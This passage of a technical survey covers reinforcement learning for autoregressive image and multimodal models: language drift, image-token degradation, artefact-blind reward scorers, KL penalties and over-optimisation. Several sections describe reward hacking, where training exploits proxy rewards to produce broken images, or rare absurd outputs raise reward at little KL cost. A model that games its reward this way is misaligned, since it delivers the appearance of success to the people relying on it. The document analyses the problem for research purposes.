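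$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the question and $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of human reasoning and answers. They prove that drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls. The proof constructs a policy that always gives the most likely correct answer, preceded by the reasoning that a human would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this policy into the original model never lowers the reward, and it makes ordinary human reasoning ever less probable. Supervised training has a finite limit, because the model has to keep giving reasonable probability to the texts it is imitating.

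Sullivan and Koller leave out models that handle images, but the construction works equally well if a high-scoring picture replaces the correct answer. A reward on the picture alone therefore permits any amount of drift in the text plan, though Sullivan and Koller stress that this doesn't mean drift will occur.

Their measure counts changes in how often the model uses normal phrasings, as well as garbled text. If people write a sum as "38 + 44" half the time and "44 + 38" the other half, a model that uses the second form once in a thousand times has a drift of 2.8 nats, and one that uses it once in a million has a drift of 6.2. The drift grows without limit as the second form becomes rarer, even though every line the model writes is normal. By this definition, ReasonGen-R1's stock phrases would count as drift, just as broken grammar would.

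Another of their theorems states that any limit on drift also limits the achievable reward. The proof depends on the model's answers. A perfect model gives wrong answers no probability, but people sometimes give them, so its drift is infinite even if its reasoning reads like ordinary human writing. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and argue that if human-like reasoning leads to answers people wouldn't reach, its meaning must have changed. They didn't test the theorem experimentally, and it doesn't show that keeping the text readable must reduce reward by much. They do cite DeepSeek-R1's developers, who made their model's reasoning more readable by discouraging it from mixing languages, which reduced performance somewhat.

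Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, some with DAPO and others by imitating written solutions. They then cut off each piece of reasoning at different points and had other language models guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. They treated reasoning as more legible when the answer was easier to guess.

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after imitation | Legibility of RLVR text relative to imitation |
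|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.79 | 0.63 | +0.02 |

The last column sums up the differences across all cut-off points. The gaps were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with equal accuracy. Qwen could already solve most of these problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. Llama and Gemma runs that differed only in random seed were also less legible to one another after RLVR than after imitation, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction.

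However, the comparison is with models that imitated written solutions, which are likely to be easy to follow, so it doesn't show how much less legible RLVR made the text. The printed examples are stilted but readable. In a problem about the price of grooming a dog, Llama writes "The total cost of the dog is $100", and Gemma states twice in a row that "Chicken sausages are 38". These slips are comparable to UniGRPO's. Larger systems have produced less legible text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning containing the line "Ear illusions", and they cite a study in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance.

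If Sullivan and Koller are right about new behaviour, supervised plans might protect an image generator's language, because reinforcement learning would start from text that already works for the task. ReasonGen-R1's run without supervised plans could have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues compare it with the full system only on benchmark scores.

### Does training on images damage language ability?

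Image training might also make a model lose language ability by changing weights that the two tasks share. Wang and colleagues suspected this had happened in SimpleAR, but their evidence was indirect. A direct test would measure language ability before and after image training.

The closest case is in *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2025). During training, a model describes a photograph and then draws a new picture from the description. The reward is the CLIP similarity between the photograph and the new picture. Like the message in the translation game, the description affects the reward only through the output of the second step. Yan and colleagues applied the method to Janus-Pro, which uses one network for both steps, and to UniWorld, which uses a frozen diffusion model to draw the picture. That diffusion model receives the language model's internal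 state after the last word, not the words themselves, so the wording is even less constrained.

They tested both models on MMBench and MMMU, two sets of mostly multiple-choice questions about images:

| Model | MMBench before | MMBench after | MMMU before | MMMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld | 83.5 | 84.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Janus-Pro | 79.2 | 80.3 | 41.0 | 41.6 |

Neither model lost much, and some skills improved greatly. On a test of detecting small objects, for example, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.45. However, Yan and colleagues report a trade-off on tasks that involve reading a lot of text in images.

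The descriptions also seem to have stayed readable. Four commercial language models, used as judges, preferred them to Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions 76% of the time on average. Against GPT-4o's descriptions, the judges' preference rates ranged from 21% to 89%. Such judges might reward extra detail and overlook clumsy wording, but badly garbled text would be unlikely to win three quarters of its comparisons.

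These results don't settle Wang and colleagues' question, because the training also rewarded the model for describing images, which could have preserved abilities that training on drawing alone would erode. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to writing, since a model can pick the right option without composing a sentence. UniGRPO would be a poor test case too, because Bagel has largely separate weights for text and images. A better test would be to train Janus-Pro only on its image tokens, as Jiang and colleagues did in one version of T2I-R1, and then compare its written answers with those of the original model.

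## 2025–2026: how image-token sequences degrade

Damage to the pictures is better documented than damage to the text plans. In *STAGE*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro-7B with GRPO on a reward that follows GenEval's rules. In one run, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.01, the model gradually lost its ability to draw a bicycle. The original model drew bicycles well, but the later images had broken structures.

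The reward gives the model little reason to keep a bicycle intact. For counting prompts, it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects requested and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number detected. A picture with two of three requested bicycles scores 0.67, and a picture with three scores 1, even if the wheels are bent, as long as GenEval's detector still recognises them.

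T2I-R1 also used a β of 0.01, but with a learning rate one fifth as high, so runs with the same β can drift by very different amounts. Ma and colleagues report that structural damage is most likely with high learning rates, long runs or a weak KL penalty. They show the bicycles for only one combination of settings, so the example can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of β.

### Backgrounds pushed both ways

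Ma and colleagues trace part of the damage to backgrounds. Pictures that a model generates from one prompt often differ in the main object but share nearly the same grass, wall or sky. GRPO gives every token in a picture the same advantage, so it makes a patch of grass more likely in a high-scoring picture and a nearly identical patch less likely in a low-scoring one.

When the patches are truly identical, this does no harm. If all eight images have the same token $x$ at a position, and the same tokens before it, their updates add up to

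$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \nabla \ln \pi(x) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\Big) \nabla \ln \pi(x) = 0$$

because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Real images only come close to this. The earlier tokens differ, and two codebook entries with different indices can decode to almost the same patch. Suppose entries 501 and 9,240 both look like pale blue sky, and 501 happens to occur more often in the pictures that scored well. Training then shifts probability from 9,240 to 501. The picture hardly changes and the reward doesn't improve, but the policy has moved away from the reference model. Hundreds of background patches in every image can add to this drift.

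The first remedy is to shrink the advantage of such tokens. Let $q_{i,t}$ be the codebook vector at position $t$ of image $i$, and let $O_i$ be the set of images whose advantage has the opposite sign. The average similarity is

$$\text{Sim}(i,t) = \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j \in O_i} \cos(q_{i,t},\, q_{j,t})$$

and the token's new advantage is

$$\tilde A_{i,t} = \text{Norm}\big(1 - \text{Sim}(i,t)\big)\, A_i$$

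where Norm rescales the weight to lie between 0 and 1. If Norm simply halves its input, a patch with a similarity of 0.9 keeps 5% of its advantage, and one with a similarity of 0.1 keeps 45%.

The KL penalty changes in the other direction. Its weight at each position becomes

$$\beta_{i,t} = \big(0.5 + 0.5\,\text{clip}(\text{Sim}(i,t) + 1)\big)\,\beta$$

Ma and colleagues don't give the clipping limits, but the weight never drops below half of β and is larger where the images are similar. Background tokens therefore get a weaker push from the reward and a stronger pull towards the reference model.

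The reweighting may act partly like plain GRPO with a larger β. If Norm halves its input, every token with a similarity above zero loses at least half its advantage, while its KL weight falls by much less or not at all. Ma and colleagues don't compare their method with plain GRPO at a larger β, but they report that it raised the GenEval score faster than training without reweighting, which a larger β alone would be unlikely to do.

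### Tied scores and unstable entropy

The second diagnosis is that the reward is too coarse. Under GenEval's rules, very different pictures of a red apple all score 1, so many groups have tied or nearly tied scores. If seven of eight pictures are right, each success gets an advantage of only 0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65.

These scores do not favour any particular level of uncertainty. Ma and colleagues found that policy entropy swung up and down during training while the KL divergence grew quickly. They suggest that some prompts raise entropy and others lower it. With smoother rewards, such as the combination used in T2I-R1, entropy declined steadily, as it had in AR-GRPO.

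Steady decline isn't always harmful. Ma and colleagues varied the untrained model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are, and found that intermediate temperatures worked best. High temperatures damaged the structure of objects and lowered GenEval scores, while very low ones reduced variety and lowered predicted human preference.

Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward:

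$$R_i^{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{1 + \big(H_{\text{ref}}(o_i) - H_\theta(o_i)\big)^2}$$

Here $H_\theta(o_i)$ is the policy's average entropy over the tokens of image $o_i$, and $H_{\text{ref}}(o_i)$ is the reference model's entropy over the same tokens. Only the highest-scoring images in a group get the bonus, which is multiplied by 0.4.

Suppose all eight images score 1. With the bonus, an image on which the two entropies match gets 1.4, and one with a gap of 0.5 gets 1.32. GRPO's normalisation turns these small differences into full-sized advantages. Training on prompts that the model has already mastered, which previously provided no learning signal, now moves its entropy back towards the reference model's. Like ReasonGen-R1's entropy targets, the bonus doesn't constrain which tokens the model chooses.

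Two variants worked less well. Giving the bonus to every image made training less stable, because images that did not match the prompt could still receive it. Adding the squared entropy gap directly to the loss caused entropy to rise late in training, no matter how small the term's weight was.

### Results with and without the remedies

The main experiments ran for 1,600 steps with β = 0.03, three times the value in the bicycle run. The table compares GenEval, the training reward, with T2I-CompBench's texture score and ImageReward, neither of which was part of the reward.

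| Version | GenEval | GenEval position | Texture | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Janus-Pro-7B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.493 | 0.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.609 | 0.67 |
| With entropy reward | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.603 | 0.74 |
| With entropy reward and reweighting | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.644 | 0.80 |
| With entropy reward, no KL for tied groups | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.621 | 0.77 |
| Plain GRPO, no KL for tied groups | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.656 | 0.76 |

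The full method's best checkpoint reached 0.89, and the table gives its last.

The results for plain GRPO fit the usual pattern of over-optimisation. The training score rose by 0.08, while ImageReward, HPS and a measure of attractiveness fell below their starting values. The texture score improved, so some of what the model learned was useful. With both remedies, ImageReward ended slightly above the original model's, although attractiveness was still slightly lower (5.65 compared with 5.68).

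The last two rows show results for a shortcut from DAPO, which discards groups whose scores are all equal. Ma and colleagues dropped the KL penalty for those groups. Tied groups have zero advantage, so the KL penalty is the only part of plain GRPO that acts on them, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Without it, plain GRPO's GenEval score fell from 0.86 to 0.81, and its position score ended below the original model's.

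Ma and colleagues dropped the KL penalty only for groups with equal scores. With the entropy reward in place, this left GenEval at 0.87 and slightly improved the other two tests. They nevertheless saw larger swings during training and worse-looking images. ImageReward was higher without the penalty in both comparisons, so the test scores alone don't support keeping it for these groups.

The remedies mattered more on a smaller model. Ma and colleagues applied the same settings to Janus-Pro-1B without retuning them, and plain GRPO lowered its GenEval score from 0.64 to 0.57 and its counting score from 0.41 to 0.26. Adding the entropy reward alone raised the GenEval score to 0.78 instead, and reweighting added another 0.02. With plain GRPO, even the training score fell, so this was a breakdown of training and not over-optimisation in the strict sense.

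Plain GRPO made pictures generated from the same prompt more alike. Ma and colleagues show that their method usually preserved more variety, such as differences in a cow's pose, but sometimes reduced it when the main object stood out strongly from the background. They recommend short training runs and call long-term stability an open problem.

### Which tokens should the reward change?

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis*, chose tokens by the model's uncertainty. They first studied T2I-R1 and found that images with lower average token entropy tended to get higher rewards. Rewards were also higher when entropy varied less between repeated generations from the same prompt and plan. Uncertain text plans tended to lead to images with lower rewards.

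These are correlations with the training reward, so they don't show that lowering entropy makes pictures better. A plain scene with one clear object could have low entropy and also get a high score from a detector.

Their method, EG-GRPO, ranks the tokens of each output by entropy, separately for the plan and the image. The least uncertain 20% receive no push from the reward and respond only to the KL penalty. The most uncertain 50% receive a bonus, and the rest follow ordinary GRPO:

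$$\tilde A_t = M_t A + U_t\, \lambda \bar H_t$$

Here $M_t$ is 0 for the least uncertain tokens and 1 for the rest, $U_t$ is 1 for the most uncertain tokens and 0 for the rest, and $\bar H_t$ is the entropy as a fraction of its maximum. The weight λ is chosen so that the bonus roughly replaces the updates removed elsewhere.

The size of the bonus depends only on how uncertain the model was, not on which token it then drew. If training uses each batch only once, the bonus therefore contributes zero to the gradient on average, like ReasonGen-R1's entropy term taken literally, and mainly adds noise. Song and colleagues expect it to speed up learning at uncertain positions, but sparing the confident tokens is more likely to matter.

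Starting from Janus-Pro-7B, with β = 0.01 and T2I-R1's prompts, Song and colleagues obtained these T2I-CompBench scores:

| Tokens with entropy guidance | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (T2I-R1) | 82.58 | 58.67 | 76.94 |
| Text plan only | 81.29 | 55.68 | 74.10 |
| Image only | 79.25 | 53.73 | 72.46 |
| Both | 84.11 | 60.88 | 77.38 |

Guiding only the image tokens scored about 3 to 5 points lower than no guidance, while guiding both kinds of token scored 0.4 to 2.2 points higher. Song and colleagues suggest that treating one kind of token differently unbalances training. They may be right, but these results give little support to the idea that sparing confident image tokens helps by itself. They also didn't test the exclusion and the bonus separately.

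Image variety, measured by the Vendi score, hardly changed. Among images of similar quality, the score was 2.593 for EG-GRPO and 2.592 for T2I-R1. During ordinary GRPO training, it fell from 2.731 at step 100 to 2.716 at step 800.

The two methods may treat backgrounds differently. If many codebook entries would make an equally good patch of sky, the model's entropy there is high even though its choice barely affects the picture. STAGE would weaken the reward's effect on such a patch because it looks the same in every image, whereas EG-GRPO could include it among the tokens that get a bonus. No one has compared the two methods with everything else held equal.

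### Saturated colours, plain scenes and extra limbs

Hong and colleagues studied how different rewards affect the generated images by training Janus-Pro-1B on T2I-R1's prompts for about 3,000 steps with one of four rewards: HPS, the GroundingDINO detector, both together, or the ORM. They saw similar trends when they repeated the experiment on the 7B model.

Each reward mainly improved the measures that resembled it. Training on the detector or the ORM raised both scores but lowered HPS, predicted attractiveness and a measure of technical quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and attractiveness but made the images match their prompts less well. No reward consistently improved VQAScore, PickScore or UnifiedReward.

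The HPS run degraded the most. Its measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plot only the first part. Their paper and supplement state neither the KL weight nor the learning rate. If they used T2I-R1's settings as well as its prompts, the KL weight β was 0.01, but since they don't report it, the collapse isn't evidence for or against any particular value.

The images changed in recognisable ways:

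- HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. Adding the detector to the reward didn't remove them.
- The detector and the ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects.
- All four rewards produced pictures with structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

A detector or a yes/no question about the prompt can easily miss such faults. Bare, object-centred scenes may also partly explain why people ranked the images from T2I-R1's VQA-only version last.

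Hong and colleagues directly tested whether scorers detect visible artefacts. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pair containing a clean image and one with visible artefacts for the same prompt. They then checked which image each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the faulty image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
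| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GroundingDINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS was about as accurate as chance. MANIQA, which AR-GRPO used to reward image quality, scored the faulty picture higher 60% of the time. The ORM and the detector had similar accuracies to HPS, but this was because they usually gave both pictures the same score. When their scores differed, the clean picture scored higher in about three quarters of cases.

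That difference matters in training, because a tie neither rewards nor discourages the artefact. HPS always scores one picture higher, and if its scoring depends little on structure, it can reinforce faults that happen to come with brighter colours.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning causes these faults. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that measures how realistic and physically plausible images are, the 1B model scored 0.764 before reinforcement learning, and the versions trained on existing rewards scored between 0.756 and 0.784. The rewards seem mostly to have left existing faults in place. Hong and colleagues treat the faults as a form of reward hacking, but they don't count artefacts before and after training, which would show whether artefacts became more common.

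### A reward for the absence of artefacts

The last row of the table is ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. It scores the answer "no" in the same way that T2I-R1's VQA reward scores "yes". Question answering can therefore detect damaged structure if the question is about it.

The question's wording came from an automatic search. A language model proposed rewrites based on cases the current question got wrong, and the search kept those that best separated about 200 labelled images. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used in the search, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too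 high.

Adding ArtifactReward to each training reward gave these realism scores on WISE, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| T2I-R1's combination | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

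On the 7B model, training on HPS or the detector alone made the pictures less realistic than no training. On the 1B model, every reward improved realism, perhaps because that model's realism started much lower. ArtifactReward helped in every case and also raised all the EvalAlign scores, to between 0.88 and 0.93 for the 1B model.

When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS on the 1B model, the WISE score for aesthetics fell from 0.612 to 0.547, probably because the colours were less intense. These evaluations rely on other AI models, not people. ArtifactReward is also a proxy. It is wrong on about one in five test pairs, and with longer training the image model could learn to exploit the faults that ArtifactReward misses.

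### Lettering inside images

Lettering is a sensitive test of image tokens. In a 384-pixel image, a 16 × 16-pixel patch can contain most of a small letter, so a single wrong token may change it into another.

Reinforcement learning clearly helps when the reward reads the letters. Ma and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B with text-recognition software and the reward

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\, 0\right)$$

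where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is its intended length. "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" needs one edit out of four letters and scores 0.75. On about 1,000 test prompts, the average rose from 0.21 to 0.46 with plain GRPO and to 0.49 with reweighting. The test uses the same measure as the reward, and in some of the printed examples plain GRPO's lettering looks worse than the original model's.

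*X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger result. The reward combined two text-recognition systems with HPSv2, UnifiedReward and a vision-language model that checked the image against the prompt. Of the 180,000 training prompts, 50,000 were for images containing lettering. Training lasted only 200 steps, with a KL weight of 0.01, but each step used a batch of 512 with 16 images per prompt.

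The finished X-Omni model scored 0.901 for English lettering on OneIG-Bench, compared with 0.857 for GPT-4o and 0.001 for Janus-Pro. On a test of longer English texts, it scored 0.900, behind GPT-4o's 0.956. Geng and colleagues plot a steady improvement in lettering during reinforcement learning, but the final scores also reflect pretraining and the decoder. X-Omni turns its image tokens into pixels with a large diffusion model, which may produce cleaner letters than the small decoders in Janus-Pro and LlamaGen.

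The evidence is mixed on how training without a text-recognition reward affects lettering. Wang and colleagues state that CLIP training improved SimpleAR's lettering, but support this only with before-and-after pictures. Jiang and colleagues evaluated T2I-R1 on *TIIF-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that includes lettering. T2I-R1's text score was lower than the original Janus-Pro's for both short prompts (27.60 compared with 28.83) and long ones (26.24 compared with 33.83). But on Ma and colleagues' test, T2I-R1 scored slightly higher than the original (0.23 compared with 0.21).

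None of T2I-R1's three rewards measures spelling, so training could improve or worsen the lettering without changing the reward much. The text plan may also affect the lettering, since a plan that paraphrases a long prompt can leave out the exact words to be written, as one of ReasonGen-R1's plans did. Scores for the version of T2I-R1 trained without plans would help separate the two explanations.

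### Repetition in image tokens

In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured repetition of image tokens directly, but only in pretrained models with no reinforcement learning. They filled the first 20% of an image's token positions with copies of one token, then had the model generate the rest by always choosing the most likely next token. Their repetition rate is the share of generated tokens that match the copied one.

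| Model | With a prompt | Without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Lumina-mGPT 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| LlamaGen | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In every case, more than half of the continuation's tokens were copies of the planted token, and the prompt made little difference. Even without planted tokens, always choosing the most likely token produced nearly single-coloured images.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this isn't a failure of pretraining. Most of a typical photograph is smooth areas, where the best prediction is more of the same. They prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer trained on simplified images, each with a short run of object tokens on a background of one repeated token. The trained model predicts almost every token correctly, but if it always picks the most likely token, it repeats the background and never draws the object.

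Ordinary generation avoids this by sampling at random and by using classifier-free guidance, which combines the log-probabilities with and without the prompt:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{cond}} + \lambda\,(\ell_{\text{cond}} - \ell_{\text{uncond}})$$

Suppose that repeating the background has a log-probability of −0.5 with the prompt and −0.4 without it, while starting to draw an orange has −1.5 with the prompt and −4.0 without it. With λ = 1, the background scores −0.6 and the orange scores 1.0, so the model draws the orange. Both predictions include the tendency to repeat, and the subtraction removes most of it.

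This bias could make it easy for a trained model to degrade into repetition, since a KL penalty does little to discourage patches that the reference model already considers likely. Reinforcement learning also tends to lower entropy, which brings random sampling closer to always choosing the most likely token. The simpler scenes that Hong and colleagues saw under detector and ORM rewards would fit this explanation, but a reward that ignores the background can also produce simple scenes.

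None of the reinforcement learning studies reports how often image tokens repeat before and after training. Ma and colleagues compared tokens at the same position in different images, which measures how similar the images are, not repetition within an image. A more useful study would compare each token with its neighbours to the left and above, using the same prompts and guidance before and after training.

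X-Omni is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make repetition worse. After reinforcement learning, it generates good images without guidance, whereas images from Emu3 and Janus-Pro get much worse without it. But Geng and colleagues don't show whether X-Omni could already do this before reinforcement learning. Its tokens also come from an encoder trained to recognise what an image shows, so they may repeat less than tokens trained to reproduce pixels.

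## 2022–2026: does the KL penalty prevent over-optimisation?

Pictures got worse in several of these runs even with a KL penalty, at β values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Those penalties may have been too weak. But a stronger penalty also limits what the model learns, so penalised models could suffer less damage only because they have learned less. A fair test would compare a penalised model with an unpenalised one that has learned just as much.

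### Much like stopping early

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran such a test on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion.

Most of their runs had no KL penalty. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score followed

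$$R = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score starts at 0 and peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a$ were three times $b$, for example, the peak would come at a divergence of about 55 nats, and by about 403 nats the whole gain would be gone.

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At any given divergence, penalised and unpenalised runs had the same gold score. The penalty only made a run settle at a smaller divergence, which an unpenalised run also passes through, so they compare the penalty to early stopping. Penalised runs did reach a higher proxy score at the same divergence, but their gold score was no higher.

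A KL penalty is still convenient because the run settles by itself. However, choosing β requires knowing roughly where the gold score peaks, as does choosing a stopping point. Better reward models helped more, with larger proxy models and more comparison data both raising the gold score that training could reach.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty may depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

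*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in DPO and related methods, which have the KL penalty built in. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula above fitted the results well, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### Large reward at almost no KL cost

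Using divergence to decide when to stop makes sense only if a small divergence means little damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.)

They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The important property of the error is how quickly large values become rare. The probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially if the error is light-tailed, but more slowly if it is heavy-tailed, which makes extreme errors more likely.

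Suppose that most outputs have a reward near 0, but a few absurd ones get huge rewards by mistake, and an output with ten times the reward is a hundred times rarer. A policy can then copy the reference model almost all the time and produce one absurd output slightly more often. If the reference model gives that output a probability $q$ and the policy gives it $p$, the divergence is

$$p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

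| Reward of the absurd output | Reference probability | Probability under the policy | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 10 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 10 | 0.00015 |

The average reward rises by 10 in every row, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. A user would see almost no change, because at least 99% of the outputs are as good as before. At β = 0.1, the penalty in the first row would be 0.008, far smaller than the gain of 10.

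Light tails prevent this. If an output with reward $r$ had a reference probability of $e^{-r}$, raising the probability of an output with reward 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

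Their tests suggest that language reward models fall in the safe, light-tailed case. They scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model of similar size, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. The best one scored only about 1.9 above average and was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

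Image rewards are safer still in this respect because they are bounded. A VQA probability can't exceed 1, so moving 1% of the outputs can raise the average by at most 0.01, and a CLIP cosine has an upper limit too. GRPO also caps each image's advantage at 2.65 in a group of eight, however large its reward. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore can't explain the damage that CLIP and VQA rewards have caused. Small score differences, like those in the earlier three-output example, are a more likely cause, because a weak penalty lets the model favour a garbled output that scores only slightly better than a good one.

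### An optimum with very few outputs

The KL penalty may also do less to preserve variety than people expect. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the known formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and ask whether that policy is varied at all. If it isn't, improving the training algorithm can't help, because even a perfect algorithm would arrive at the same narrow policy.

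GX-Chen and colleagues make a two-part argument. First, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their odds in the optimal policy are $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

CLIP scores lie much closer together, but GRPO's normalisation offsets this. In the earlier group of four images, the standard deviation of the cosines was 0.0187, so a nominal β of 0.01 acts like 0.000187. Two equally likely pictures with cosines of 0.30 and 0.31 would then have odds of about 10²³ to one. Under the forward KL, whose gradient GRPO usually follows, the picture at 0.30 would appear about 0.9% of the time, which is far less extreme but still means a user would nearly always get the other picture. This agrees with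 GX-Chen and colleagues' view that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps, not on the direction of the KL.

The second part concerns outputs with equal rewards, which are common when a scorer returns only "yes" or "no". The formula keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model draws a red apple on a table 99 times as often as one on a tree, and both pictures get the same reward, the optimal policy also draws the first 99 times as often.

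### Experiments on language and molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write either 1 or 2 in a set format. Both answers earned the same reward of 1. They tried several values of β, the weight of the KL penalty, between 0.001 and 0.03, with several random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the answers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

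This is more collapse than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the original balance between 1 and 2, so the answer that was less likely at the start stays less likely. Random fluctuations during training probably caused some of the collapse by reinforcing whichever answer happened to come up more often.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all outputs that score above a threshold. It picks the one that the reference model considers most likely, $z$, and gives every good output $y$ the reward

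$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Rare good outputs thus get a bonus. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(z)}{\beta}\right)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $y$, so all good outputs end up equally likely. In the task with two answers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

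The gains were smaller on open-ended questions, where the policy was Qwen3-1.7B and a second reward model, not used in training, judged the answers. The last column shows the estimated number of clearly different answers the model gives to one question.

| Training | Training reward | Second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 4.01 |
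| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 3.96 |
| MARA, textbook KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 4.62 |

Ordinary GRPO hardly reduced the number of different answers, and the wording became more varied, so there was little collapse to correct. The uncertainty in the last column is about 0.25, so only MARA with the forward KL shows a clear gain. A measure of semantic diversity fell slightly with every method.

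REINVENT is an established system that writes chemical structures as text. Adding MARA to it produced 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules on average, though the molecules did not differ more in their overall structure.

The MARA paper does not test the method on images, where it could be risky because it treats every output above the threshold as good. In the three-output example, a threshold of 0.30 would admit the garbled output along with the other two, and each would get a third of the probability. The ordinary penalty at β = 0.1 held the garbled output to 0.04% because it had a low probability under the reference model. MARA removes that protection, so it suits rewards that are hard to exploit, such as a check on whether an arithmetic answer is correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the output's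 current probability, to make probabilities proportional to reward. With this method too, a garbled output with a high score would become common.

### Varying the penalty on image tokens

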